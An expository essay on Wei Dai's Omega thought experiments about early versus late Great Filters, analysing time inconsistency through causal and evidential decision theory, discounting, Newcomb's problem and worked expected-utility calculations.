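# Time Inconsistency When a Predicted Future Choice Decides the Timing of a Catastrophe

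## The two cases and the ideas they rest on

Time inconsistency, also called dynamic inconsistency, is a conflict between what a person would now choose for her later self and what that later self will choose. In April 2010 the computer engineer Wei Dai described two imaginary cases in which such a conflict seems to arise because someone has predicted the later choice, and the prediction determines when a catastrophe may strike. The cases appear in *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010), a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and rational choice. Both involve Omega, an imaginary being that tells the truth and predicts people's choices with very high or perfect accuracy. Omega is a stock figure in this literature, useful because it makes the odds and the stakes exact.

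### The five-year case

Omega announces that it will throw a fair coin once. If the coin lands heads, Omega will wipe out humanity; if it lands tails, nothing will happen. Omega will throw the coin either one minute from now or five years from now, depending on which date you will choose 4 years and 364 days from now. By then the earlier date will be long past and the later one a day away, so Omega predicts your choice in advance and throws the coin on the date it predicts you will choose.

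Omega first predicts which option your later self will choose. If it predicts "one minute", it throws the coin after one minute, and if the coin lands heads, humanity is destroyed. If it predicts "five years", it waits. After 4 years and 364 days, your later self makes the choice, if humanity still exists. One day later, Omega throws the coin if it predicted "five years".

| | Omega predicts "one minute" | Omega predicts "five years" |
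|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | Humanity dies a minute from now. Your later self never exists and never chooses. | Everyone gets five more years. Your later self chooses, and humanity dies the next day. |
| **Tails** | Humanity survives the throw. Your later self chooses almost five years afterwards, with nothing more to fear from the coin. | Your later self chooses with the throw still to come. Humanity survives it the next day. |

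In the top left cell, nobody ever makes the choice that Omega predicted, because the prediction led to the chooser's death. Omega must therefore be predicting what your later self would choose if given the chance. Dai does not state this explicitly, but the case makes no sense without it.

Dai calls the catastrophe a filter. The filter is early if it happens before the later self chooses, and late if it happens after.

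### The button case

In this case, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago and predicted whether you would press a certain button. It then flipped a presumably fair coin. On tails, it did nothing more. On heads, it programmed the device. If it had predicted that you would press the button, it set the device to destroy the Earth right after you press. If it had predicted that you would not, it set the device to destroy the Earth immediately, a million years ago. Today Omega shows you the button, tells you everything except how the coin landed, and lets you choose whether to press.

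| | Omega predicted that you would press | Omega predicted that you would not press |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | The Earth lasts until today. You press, and the device destroys it. | The device destroyed the Earth a million years ago. You never exist. |
| **Tails** | You press, and nothing happens. | You do not press, and nothing happens. |

Pressing the button goes with the late filter and not pressing with the early one, so pressing takes the place of choosing "five years". But in the five-year case, you hear of the arrangement before Omega has acted, and you have almost five years to prepare your later self for the choice. A commenter under Dai's post objected that this makes the cases different, since nobody facing the button ever had the opportunity to commit in advance. The cases also differ in what the choice causes. If the coin fell heads, your press sets off the device, whereas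 the later self's choice in the five-year case sets off nothing, because Omega fixed the date of the throw years before.

### The Great Filter

Dai was answering the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the filter in his title is Hanson's idea. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) noted that life on Earth spreads into every niche it can reach. He expected some descendants of any advanced civilisation to spread through space in the same way, quickly on cosmological timescales and with visible effects on stars and galaxies. Yet we see no trace of this among the billion trillion stars in our past universe. Hanson concluded that at least one step on the path from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads through space must be very hard to pass. His sketch of the path begins with the right kind of star system and a molecule that copies itself, then continues through simple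 cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life and tool-using animals with big brains to where we are now, and finally to the colonisation of space.

Where the hard step falls matters to us because we are partway along the path. If it was the first self-copying molecule, or the first complex cell, our ancestors got past it and we may yet reach the stars. If it is still ahead, almost every civilisation at our stage fails, and we have no reason to think we will be luckier. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hoped that Mars would prove lifeless, because life that had arisen there independently would suggest that the early steps are easy, making it more likely that the hard one is still to come. Hanson's *Very Bad News* (2010), the post that prompted Dai's reply, reported Katja Grace's further argument that our existence at this stage already points to a filter ahead.

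Hanson and Bostrom both treated evidence for a late filter as bad news, and Dai disagrees, as his title makes clear. His two cases involve the same catastrophe at the same odds and differ only in when it happens. Omega's coin is a mild filter, since it lets humanity through half the time, while Hanson's filter has to stop nearly everything. But when Omega's filter stops humanity, the result is always extinction, which a great filter in Hanson's sense need not cause. *Disambiguating Doom*, another post from the same circle of writers, gives the example of a universe in which space travel is impossible, so no civilisation ever spreads, but a great many people may still be born.

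Dai added a paragraph to the post to clarify that the cases do not model decisions people really face, as some readers had thought. He meant them to establish what it would be rational to choose if anyone had the choice, and to explain why people's feelings favor the opposite choice.

### Expected utility and policies

The standard way to compare options with uncertain results is by their expected utility. Each possible outcome is given a number, its utility, that represents how much the agent wants it. To find an act's expected utility, one multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act, then adds up the products. According to the theory, a rational agent performs the act with the highest expected utility.

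The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. He reasons that if he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Let passing be worth 10 and let the effort of studying cost 2, and suppose that studying raises his chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.9. Then

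- studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7;
- not studying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.

The student treated the result as if it were already fixed, when his own act has an influence on it.

Expected utility can rank policies as well as single acts. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent might face. Picking up an umbrella this morning is an act, which might follow from the policy "take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it at home." In Dai's cases, Omega responds to something more like a policy than an act. When the coin lands heads and Omega's prediction is "one minute," the later self never acts, so Omega could only have predicted the rule that this person would have followed.

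### Prediction without causation, and Newcomb's problem

A prediction can match an event without either causing the other. A forecast of rain and the rain itself, for example, both depend on the state of the atmosphere when the forecast is made. Omega's prediction and your choice are related in the same way. Dai does not say how Omega predicts the choice, but the natural assumption is that it knows how you think, and that the way you think leads first to the prediction and later to the choice. The two therefore always or nearly always agree, but nothing you do after Omega has made its prediction can alter it.

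One commenter under Dai's post argued that a perfect predictor leaves nothing to decide. Suppose the coin in the button case fell heads. If Omega had predicted that you would not press, the Earth would be gone. You are here, so you are going to press, and the outcome is known ahead of time. Another reader asked in reply, "Known to whom?" The question is fair because the commenter assumed heads, but you have not seen the coin. If it fell tails, you would be alive whether or not you were going to press.

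People have disagreed about how to choose when a choice matches an earlier prediction that it cannot affect since at least Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969. Arbital's online article *Newcomb's Problem* calls the predictor Omega. You see a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Omega has already left, and it put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box.

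Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best effects, treating whatever the act cannot affect as fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are fixed. Whether or not the million is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so a follower of CDT takes both. This argument has the same form as the exam student's, but without his mistake, because taking a box has no influence on what Omega put in it.

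Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best evidence about how things turn out. It maximises an act's news value, which is roughly how good the news would be if you learned that you had performed it. Suppose that Omega is right 99 times in 100 and that utility equals dollars. If you take only the opaque box, the million is very probably in it, and you can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, the opaque box is very probably empty, and you can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes only the opaque box.

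Philosophers still disagree about the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer, and that causal decision theorists reply that the problem is unusual in rewarding irrationality. The same disagreement applies to Dai's cases, with a further complication. In Newcomb's problem you get to choose regardless of what Omega predicted, and the worst outcome is an empty box, whereas in Dai's cases there is no one to make the choice if one of the two predictions is made and the coin lands heads.

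### Dai's answers

In the five-year case, Dai thinks an ideally rational later self would choose the late date. He starts with the present self, who should prefer the late date because, with probability one half, it gives you and everyone else five more years of life. He hopes this is uncontroversial. If the later self then chose the early date, that would be a time inconsistency, which Dai counts against that choice. For readers who believe in many universes, he adds that choosing early shortens the lives of everyone in half of all the universes where a copy of you is making this decision.

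To Dai, the decision at the button seems "structurally no different" from the one the later self faces in the five-year case, so he would press. He states that this answer assumes human history up to now does not have negative value overall. If the coin fell heads, pressing goes with all of that history followed by destruction, and not pressing goes with no human history at all. Someone who thought the past contained more misery than good might prefer no history. Dai calls the assumption safe, "at least if the 'you' here is Robin Hanson".

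Dai writes that human beings go by what they anticipate experiencing, so they would tend to choose the early filter, wrongly in his view, and more often at the button than in the five-year case. He offers no data for this conjecture about psychology. He brought Omega into the post both to illustrate this tendency and to establish which choice is rational. One reader told him that he could have made the point more clearly by saying that an early filter destroys human history as well as the future. Dai accepted the criticism, but answered that the Omega cases were also meant to show how a real person might be drawn to the early choice.

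Dai does not say whether, in the five-year case, the later self knows on the day of the choice if Omega has already thrown the coin. If Omega throws it in public, a later self who remembers a throw knows that it came up tails and that the danger is over, while one who remembers no throw knows that it is due the next day. If Omega throws it in secret, the later self cannot tell whether the throw happened almost five years ago or will happen the next day, because tails leaves no trace. The button case leaves no such question, because you know that Omega flipped the coin a million years ago, though not which side came up.

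## What dynamic inconsistency is and what it is not

Dai objects that the early choice would make the later self time inconsistent. The LessWrong wiki entry *Dynamic inconsistency* gives an everyday example of time inconsistency. On Tuesday, a woman thinks that if she buys whisky on sale the next day and badly wants to drink it before the weekend, she still should not. On Wednesday she buys the whisky, feels the temptation and drinks it at once. Her judgement on Tuesday already covered this situation, including the temptation, so she cannot defend the drink by saying she had planned for a different situation.

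### The commitment test

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a sharper definition. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to settle a later decision early without giving anything up, she would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one she will make when the time comes. On Tuesday the whisky drinker would gladly have locked the bottle away until Saturday, so the earlier preference conflicts with the later choice.

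The word "strictly" excludes ties. If someone does not care on Monday whether she will drink tea or coffee on Tuesday, choosing tea on Tuesday does not conflict with her Monday preferences. The earlier self can fix a policy in advance as well as a single act.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, part of a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Wolfgang Schwarz states a related philosophical principle that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. A plan specifies what the agent does at each choice point. It is choosable if she could rationally pick it in a single decision among all the possible plans, sure that she would follow the one she picked. It is implementable if, at each point, she could rationally do what the plan prescribes there. The commitment test detects plans that an agent would pick in advance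 but will not carry out. The principle also rules out the reverse, in which she rationally carries out, step by step, a plan that she could not rationally have picked as a whole.

Schwarz expects the principle to hold only if the agent's basic desires stay the same and she knows that she will choose rationally at every point and revise her beliefs by conditionalisation. Conditionalisation means that when she learns something, she adopts the probabilities she previously held on the supposition that it was true. Even under these conditions, he argues, the principle can fail when someone has predicted her choice.

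His example, taken from Ahmed, is a version of Newcomb's problem with a bet added. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
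|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Each plan that includes betting "right" pays $50 less than the plan with both choices reversed, whatever the predictor foresaw. A follower of CDT who picked a whole plan at once would therefore never pick one that includes betting "right". Yet when the time comes to bet, she is almost sure that the predictor foresaw her choice of boxes, so she bets "right". She has learned nothing relevant in between, and she still wants as much money as possible.

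Schwarz thinks this need not be a flaw in CDT. He argues that the agent controls only her current choice at each stage, so treating the two choices as one credits her with control she lacks. Whether or not he is right, this problem cannot arise in Dai's cases, because each contains only one choice.

### Impatience and the discount rate

In economics, the classic source of dynamic inconsistency is the way people discount the future, giving a reward less weight the longer they must wait for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are distant, then switch to a smaller, earlier one when it comes close. For example, someone may sincerely plan to save for retirement but spend the money each time a contribution is due.

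Hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones, produces this pattern. Suppose that a reward t weeks away keeps 1/(1 + t) of its value. Delaying an immediate reward by one week then halves its value, but delaying a reward from week 10 to week 11 removes only a twelfth of its remaining value. Suppose also that someone who discounts this way can choose either $100 in week 10 or $150 in week 11, and that their utility equals the dollar amount.

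| Seen from | $100 in week 10 | $150 in week 11 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 100/11 ≈ 9.1 | 150/12 = 12.5 | $150 |
| Week 9 | 100/2 = 50 | 150/3 = 50 | None |
| Week 10 | 100/1 = 100 | 150/2 = 75 | $100 |

In week 0 she would prefer to commit to taking the $150, and would pay up to about $3.40 to do so. In week 10, if nothing binds her, she takes the $100. Decision theorists distinguish between naive choosers, who do not foresee such reversals, sophisticated choosers, who plan around them, and resolute choosers, who keep to the plan anyway.

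A constant discount rate produces no reversal. Let each week of waiting multiply a reward's value by the same number d, so that a reward t weeks away keeps d^t of its value. This is exponential discounting. Seen from week s, the two rewards are worth

- 100 × d^(10 − s) for the $100;
- 150 × d^(11 − s) for the $150.

When we divide the value of the $150 by the value of the $100, s cancels out and leaves 1.5 × d. If d is 0.8, the ratio is 1.2 and she prefers the $150 in every week up to the tenth. If d is 0.6, the ratio is 0.9 and she prefers the $100 throughout. In the second case she is extremely impatient, but she never changes her mind.

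This analysis goes back to the economist R. H. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56). Strotz imagined a man who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over a period to get the most utility from it, as he judges it today, but who is free to reconsider later. Strotz concluded that the man generally will not keep to his plan, even if all his expectations about his future desires and means prove correct.

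The best plan divides consumption so that a little more of it would add the same discounted utility at every date. As time passes, all the remaining dates come nearer by the same amount. If this changes their relative weights, the old plan is no longer the best one. Strotz proved that when the weights depend on distance from the present, their ratios stay the same only if the discount rate is constant, which he called the harmony case. In this case, a man deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 gives those years the same relative importance that he will give them in 1957, so he confirms his plan when 1957 arrives.

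Strotz treated caring about a date because of what happens on it as a separate case. He might give extra weight to drinking champagne next September 26 because it is his birthday. That weight does not grow as the day approaches, so it produces no reversal.

### Learning, changes of taste, forgetting and weakness of will

Many changes of plan involve no inconsistency. LessWrong's wiki describes someone who thinks on Tuesday that smoking is worth the money, then learns on Wednesday that it causes lung cancer and changes her mind. Even on Tuesday, she would not have wanted to commit herself to smoking if it turned out to cause cancer, and if asked, she could have said that she should stop in that case.

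Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, distinguishes intrinsic changes of preference, such as a change of taste, from those caused by a change of belief. Suppose a woman loves opera at thirty but finds it dull at fifty and lets her subscription lapse. If at thirty she was content to let her later tastes decide, her younger and older selves do not disagree about what she should do at fifty. But if she foresaw the change and wished she could force her older self to keep attending, the change of taste has caused a disagreement between them.

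The line is less clear for discounting. Economists often describe Strotz's agent as having changing tastes, as Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) do in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*. Strotz himself wrote that a man may rationally drop yesterday's plan even though his tastes have not changed unexpectedly, because his discount function has moved forward in time with him. The difference is partly one of wording, since the hyperbolic discounter applies the same formula in week 0 and week 10, but her ranking of the two rewards reverses.

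People who depart from a plan because they forgot something usually still endorse the plan. A man who forgets to buy milk, for example, has not changed his mind about buying it. The absentminded driver in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) is a harder case. He must leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

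Planning the trip in a bar, he sees that always exiting would get him 0 and never exiting would get him 1, so he decides never to exit. On reaching an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to abandon his plan. The problem remains if he can randomise. His best plan is then to exit with probability 1/3 each time, which is worth 4/3 on average. But with the beliefs that Piccione and Rubinstein find natural for him at an exit, he would rather exit with probability 2/3.

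Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because the driver's preferences have not changed and he always knew that he would reach an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ, but that a careful analysis finds no inconsistency. Either way, the puzzle depends on the fact that he cannot tell the two exits apart.

On the traditional view, weakness of will is free and intentional action against one's own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) cites J. L. Austin's example of a diner at high table who calmly, and perhaps against his principles, takes two segments of an ice-cream bombe when there is one for each person. His action conflicts with his judgement at that same moment. The hyperbolic discounter in week 10 has no such conflict, because she takes the $100 she prefers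 at that time.

*Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) discusses a different account of weakness of will, by the philosopher Richard Holton. For Holton, the central cases are failures to act on one's intentions, though he counts giving up an intention as weakness only when the person should not have given it up. This brings weakness of will closer to dynamic inconsistency, since both involve comparing an earlier state of mind with a later one. The whisky drinker may show both. If she still thinks on Wednesday that she should wait, she is also weak-willed in the traditional sense.

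### What is odd in Dai's cases

None of these explanations fits the five-year case. Dai sets aside the ways humans fall short of ideal rationality, so both selves can have the same values and the same constant discount rate, and the later self can remember everything. The later self may choose the early date because she judges it better, so she need not be acting against her own judgement.

Changing the discount function would not help either. However steeply the earlier self discounts, she wants the late date for the five extra years it may bring, as long as those years have some positive value. If the later self does not know whether Omega has thrown the coin and treats her choice as evidence about it, she can infer from choosing "one minute" that humanity has already survived the throw, and from choosing "five years" that the throw is tomorrow. She therefore prefers "one minute" at any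 discount rate, because a safe future is better than an even chance of the same future.

The later self has learned that she is alive to choose. This differs from the smoker's discovery because the earlier self took it into account. She knew that her later self would get to choose only if humanity still existed, and she wanted this self to choose the late date in that case.

An agent's preference can change after an observation even if she fully foresaw that observation. A variant of Newcomb's problem from Schwarz's *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* shows how. A follower of EDT says that she will take only the opaque box. Someone then shows her what is in it and lets her switch to both boxes for a small fee. Assume that Omega predicted her final choice. Beforehand, she wants to take one box and not switch, because that would be good evidence that the million is in the opaque box.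 Once she has seen inside, her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents, and switching gains her $1,000 minus the fee. She will want to switch whether the box is full or empty, and she can know this before she looks.

The conflict in that example, like the one in the five-year case, depends on both the prediction and the observation. Suppose Omega had picked the date by tossing another coin. The later self would still have survived, but her choice would have no connection with the date, so the earlier self would have no reason to care what she chose. Suppose instead that Omega kept its prediction but asked for a binding choice today. The person choosing would not yet have survived anything, so she would pick the late date.

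The button case fits the commitment test less neatly, because nobody who faces the button existed before the coin was flipped. One can still compare plans, as Schwarz does, by imagining a decision the agent never had the chance to make. If you could have chosen a rule for yourself before Omega flipped the coin, and you thought human history worth having, you would have chosen to press. It is less clear that refusing to press today would be inconsistent over time, since you had no preferences a million years ago that your refusal could contradict.

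## How the prediction makes the later self disagree

Dai argues for the late date in words, and the only odds in his post are those of the fair coin. Assigning values to the outcomes shows where the two selves disagree and how his two cases differ. The arithmetic here only applies the definitions of expected utility, CDT and EDT to the cases as he describes them, and none of it comes from Dai or his commenters.

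### The five-year case

Let y be the value of the next five years and V the value of everything after them, and let immediate destruction be worth 0. Assume for now that Omega never errs, and ignore the odd minute and the odd day. If the later self is going to choose "five years", everyone is sure of the five years and has an even chance of the rest. If she is going to choose "one minute", everyone has an even chance of getting both and an even chance of getting neither. Before Omega acts, therefore,

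- the late date is worth y + V/2;
- the early date is worth (y + V)/2.

The late date is worth y/2 more than the early date. The value of the long future does not affect this ranking, because the coin puts that future at the same risk on either date. With y = 5 and V = 1000, the late date is worth 505 and the early date 502.5.

Suppose that Omega throws the coin in secret. On the day of the choice, a later self who follows EDT takes choosing "one minute" as proof that humanity has already survived the throw, which makes the whole period worth y + V = 1005. Choosing "five years" is proof that the throw is tomorrow, which makes the period worth y + V/2 = 505. The later self therefore now prefers "one minute" by V/2, or 500.

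The late date is worth 505 in both calculations. The early date doubles from 502.5 to 1005 because the survivor leaves out the half of the cases in which humanity died after a minute. One commenter on *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* accepted both rankings, preferring a late toss to an early one, but an early toss that definitely came up tails to a late toss that could go either way. These rankings are consistent because the earlier self compares two tosses she has yet to face, while the later self compares a toss she would already have survived with one still to come.

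The later self also prefers the early date 200 times as strongly as the earlier self prefers the late date (500 versus 2.5). The better the long future looks, the more strongly an EDT survivor wants to choose "one minute", even though her choice does nothing to protect that future.

All this depends on Omega throwing the coin in secret. If Omega throws it in public, the later self already knows whether the danger is over. Her choice gives her no more evidence about the date, so even a follower of EDT is indifferent.

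### What a follower of CDT does on the day

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, trace the difference between the two theories to a single term. Let s be a hidden fact that the act does not cause, such as what is in Newcomb's opaque box. Let U(s, a) be the expected utility of doing a when s holds. In slightly simplified form,

- EDT values an act at the sum of P(s | a) × U(s, a) over every possible s;
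- CDT values an act at the sum of P(s) × U(s, a) over every possible s.

P(s) is the agent's probability for s, and P(s | a) is her probability for s given that she does a. Unlike a follower of CDT, a follower of EDT therefore lets the act she is considering change her view of the hidden fact.

In the five-year case, the later self does not know whether Omega has already thrown the coin. The rest of the future is worth V if it has and V/2 if it has not. The later self's choice does not change either value, so both options have the same expected utility under CDT.

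For example, suppose that before counting her survival as evidence, she would have thought herself equally likely to choose either date. Omega then waits half the time, and humanity always reaches the day of the choice. Omega throws early the other half of the time, and humanity reaches that day in only half of those cases. Given that she has survived, she should therefore be two-thirds sure that the throw is still to come. The future is worth 2/3 × 500 + 1/3 × 1000, or about 667, whatever she says to Omega.

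An indifferent later self may happen to choose the late date, but the earlier self cannot rely on it. If someone offers the later self a cup of coffee for choosing "one minute" and she follows CDT, she will take the coffee, since she loses nothing by it. Her earlier self would have given up almost 2.5 units of value to prevent that choice.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explore an idea that could break the tie. The predictor may work by simulating the agent, who may be unable to tell whether she is real or simulated. In Newcomb's problem, someone who thinks the two equally likely will take one box even under CDT. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. On average, taking one box gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

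The same reasoning would favor the late date in the five-year case. If the later self is a simulation, her answer decides when Omega throws the coin, and saying "five years" gains y/2. If she is real, she loses nothing by saying it. So if no coffee is on offer, any chance that she is the simulation is enough for her to choose "five years". But Dai does not say that Omega runs simulations, and a follower of CDT who is sure that she is real remains indifferent.

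A follower of CDT may be indifferent at the start too. Cooper and colleagues point out that the commitment she would want to make in advance depends on when she considers the question and how the predictor works. If the predictor relies on her DNA at birth, no later commitment can influence the prediction. In the five-year case, she has a causal reason to want the late date only if she can still affect whatever Omega bases its prediction on.

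### Two reasons for refusing to press

For the button case, let H be the value of human history so far and F the value of the future, and let a world in which the Earth perished a million years ago be worth 0. Seen from before the coin flip,

- a policy of pressing is worth H + F/2;
- a policy of not pressing is worth (H + F)/2.

Pressing is better by H/2 if H is positive. The formulas are the same as in the five-year case, with H replacing y and F replacing V.

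By the time you face the button, the history has already happened, so only the future is at stake. If the coin landed heads, the device must be set to respond to your press, because otherwise you would not be here.

| Value of the future | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **You press** | 0 | F |
| **You do not press** | F | F |

A follower of CDT treats the state of the device as fixed and asks what pressing would cause. If the coin landed heads, pressing destroys the Earth and not pressing saves it. If it landed tails, her choice has no effect. Not pressing is never worse and may be better, so she does not press.

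How dangerous the button seems to her depends on how likely she thinks she is to press it. If she would have thought pressing and refusing equally likely before counting her existence as evidence, the device is armed with probability 1/3, and the expected loss from pressing is F/3. The surer she is that she will refuse, the surer she is that the coin fell tails, and the safer the button seems. This never gives her a reason to press, though if she were certain of refusing, she would think the button harmless and be indifferent between pressing and refusing.

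A follower of EDT also refuses to press, but she does so because of what refusing reveals about the coin, whereas the follower of CDT refuses because pressing might set off the device. The EDT follower gives no weight to the cell in which the coin fell heads and she does not press, because that combination never occurs with a perfect predictor. She therefore takes refusing as proof that the coin fell tails, which makes history and the future together worth H + F. Pressing leaves heads and tails equally likely, for a total of H + F/2.

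Everitt and colleagues give an example in which this kind of attention to evidence looks like a mistake. They imagine a parasite that makes people fond of cats and also gives them unpleasant symptoms. Someone hands you a kitten. Petting it would be pleasant, but people with the parasite are more likely to pet kittens, so petting it is evidence that you are infected. EDT therefore advises against petting it, although leaving it alone would not cure you. An EDT survivor in the five-year case is in a similar position, because choosing "one minute" cannot make a dangerous coin safe. At the button, however, refusing does keep an armed device from going off, so followers of both theories can agree to refuse.

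### When the two selves must agree

Both disagreements are instances of a general pattern. Suppose that someone who is going to make choice a reaches the moment of choosing with probability q(a). Let R(a) be the expected value of everything if she reaches it, and N(a) the expected value if she does not. The earlier self ranks the choices by

q(a) × R(a) + (1 − q(a)) × N(a).

A later self who has reached the moment and follows EDT ranks them by R(a) alone.

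If q and N are the same for every choice and q is above zero, the two selves agree. The term with N is then a constant, so it cancels when two choices are compared. The difference between choices a and b is q × (R(a) − R(b)) for the earlier self and R(a) − R(b) for the later one, and these have the same sign.

Ordinary survival meets this condition. Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of surviving an operation on Monday and is deciding how she would spend her savings on Friday. Her plans for Friday do not affect the surgery, and if she dies, her heirs receive the same sum whatever she planned. If she is alive on Friday, she has learned that she survived, but this gives her no reason to change the plan.

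Dai's cases break the condition through q.

| Later choice | q | R | N | Value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Five years" | 1 | y + V/2 | never arises | y + V/2 |
| "One minute" | 1/2 | y + V | 0 | (y + V)/2 |
| Press | 1 | H + F/2 | never arises | H + F/2 |
| Do not press | 1/2 | H + F | 0 | (H + F)/2 |

"One minute" and not pressing have the better R because they come with a lower chance of getting to choose. The earlier self counts that lower chance against them, but the later self leaves it out of her calculation because she has already reached the choice. A choice can also break the condition through N. This happens in counterfactual mugging, a problem that, according to LessWrong, makes followers of both CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent.

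Formal work on decisions often assumes dynamic consistency from the start. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) gives a standard axiom of dynamic consistency and describes it as well known.

 

A mixed plan gives someone f if an event happens and g if it does not. The axiom requires that she prefer the mixed plan to g beforehand if and only if she prefers f to g after learning that the event has happened.

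In the five-year case, let f be choosing "five years", let g be choosing "one minute", and let the event be that humanity is alive on the day of the choice. The mixed plan would have to give the results of "five years" if humanity is alive that day and the results of "one minute" if it is not. No such plan exists, because if the later self is going to choose "five years", Omega waits and humanity is certain to be alive that day.

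One could restore a fixed event by describing the possibilities more finely, as combinations of Omega's prediction and the result of the coin toss. The later choice then changes nothing within any combination. If the earlier self also holds the probabilities of the combinations fixed, both selves are indifferent, and they agree only because the earlier self has given up her reason for wanting the late date.

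The condition on q and N guarantees agreement only between selves who maximize expected utility. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) considers people who decide in advance how to respond to each possible set of data, and who may have no probabilities to revise. They can use minimax regret, which favors the rule whose largest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest. Someone who picks a rule this way may want to depart from it once she sees the data, even though no one has predicted her choice. Minimax regret does not naturally divide into separate preferences for each set of data, so her earlier ranking need not match her later one.

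Most everyday plans don't raise these difficulties. DiGiovanni observes in *Against dynamic consistency* that what a person knows and believes usually doesn't change in any relevant way between forming an intention and acting on it. In other cases, the intention itself settles what she will do, so her later self has nothing to decide. But in the five-year case, the later self has learned that humanity is alive, and she is still free to choose.

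Better foresight does not remove the conflict either. Everitt and colleagues attribute time inconsistency to bad planning, in which an agent wrongly predicts her own actions. They avoid it by having the agent work backwards from her last choice. In the five-year case, a follower of EDT who plans this way foresees that she will choose "one minute", and she never changes her mind. But her prospects are worth 502.5 when they could have been worth 505, so she would still like to bind her later self.

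### A predictor who makes mistakes

Omega has been a perfect predictor so far, but a much less accurate one can create the same kind of problem. Cooper and colleagues work through a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. A policy of taking one box is then worth $750,000 on average, and a policy of taking both is worth $251,000. Everitt and colleagues add that if the stakes are high enough, a predictor only has to be slightly better than random. They mention employers judging whether employees are trustworthy and parents guessing what their children intend.

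Let Omega be right with probability p, whichever choice the person is going to make. In the five-year case, an early throw is worth (y + V)/2 and a late throw is worth y/2 more. If the later self is going to choose "five years", Omega waits with probability p. If she is going to choose "one minute", Omega waits by mistake with probability 1 − p. The late choice is therefore ahead by

(p − (1 − p)) × y/2 = (2p − 1) × y/2,

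which is positive whenever p is above 1/2.

The EDT survivor's preference also reverses at p = 1/2. Given that she has survived, the future is worth V/(1 + p) if she chooses "five years" and V/(2 − p) if she chooses "one minute". With p = 0.9 and V = 1000, these are about 526 and 909. "One minute" is better for her at any p above 1/2, so the two selves disagree whenever the prediction is more accurate than chance.

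The button case is much less forgiving. On tails, everyone gets H + F whatever they choose, so only heads matters. Someone who is going to press gets H if Omega predicts correctly and nothing if it does not. Someone who is not going to press gets nothing if Omega predicts correctly. But if Omega wrongly predicts that she will press, it sets the device to go off after a press that never comes, and she keeps both the history and the future. Pressing is the better policy only if

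p × H > (1 − p) × (H + F), which means p > (H + F)/(2H + F).

Omega must be right more than 2/3 of the time if the future is worth as much as the past, and more than 100/101 of the time (about 99.0%) if the future is worth 99 times as much. The table uses y = 5 and V = 1000 for the five-year case, and H = 1 and F = 99 for the button.

| Omega's accuracy | "Five years" | "One minute" | Press | Do not press |
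|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 504.75 | 502.75 | 50.45 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 504.975 | 502.525 | 50.495 | 50.5 |
| 0.999 | 504.9975 | 502.5025 | 50.4995 | 50.05 |
| 1 | 505 | 502.5 | 50.5 | 50 |

At 99% accuracy, not pressing is still slightly better when judged from before the coin flip. A later self at the button refuses to press at any accuracy above zero, because anyone who is there and does not press is safe. The policy chosen in advance and the choice made on the day are therefore the same when accuracy is below the threshold.

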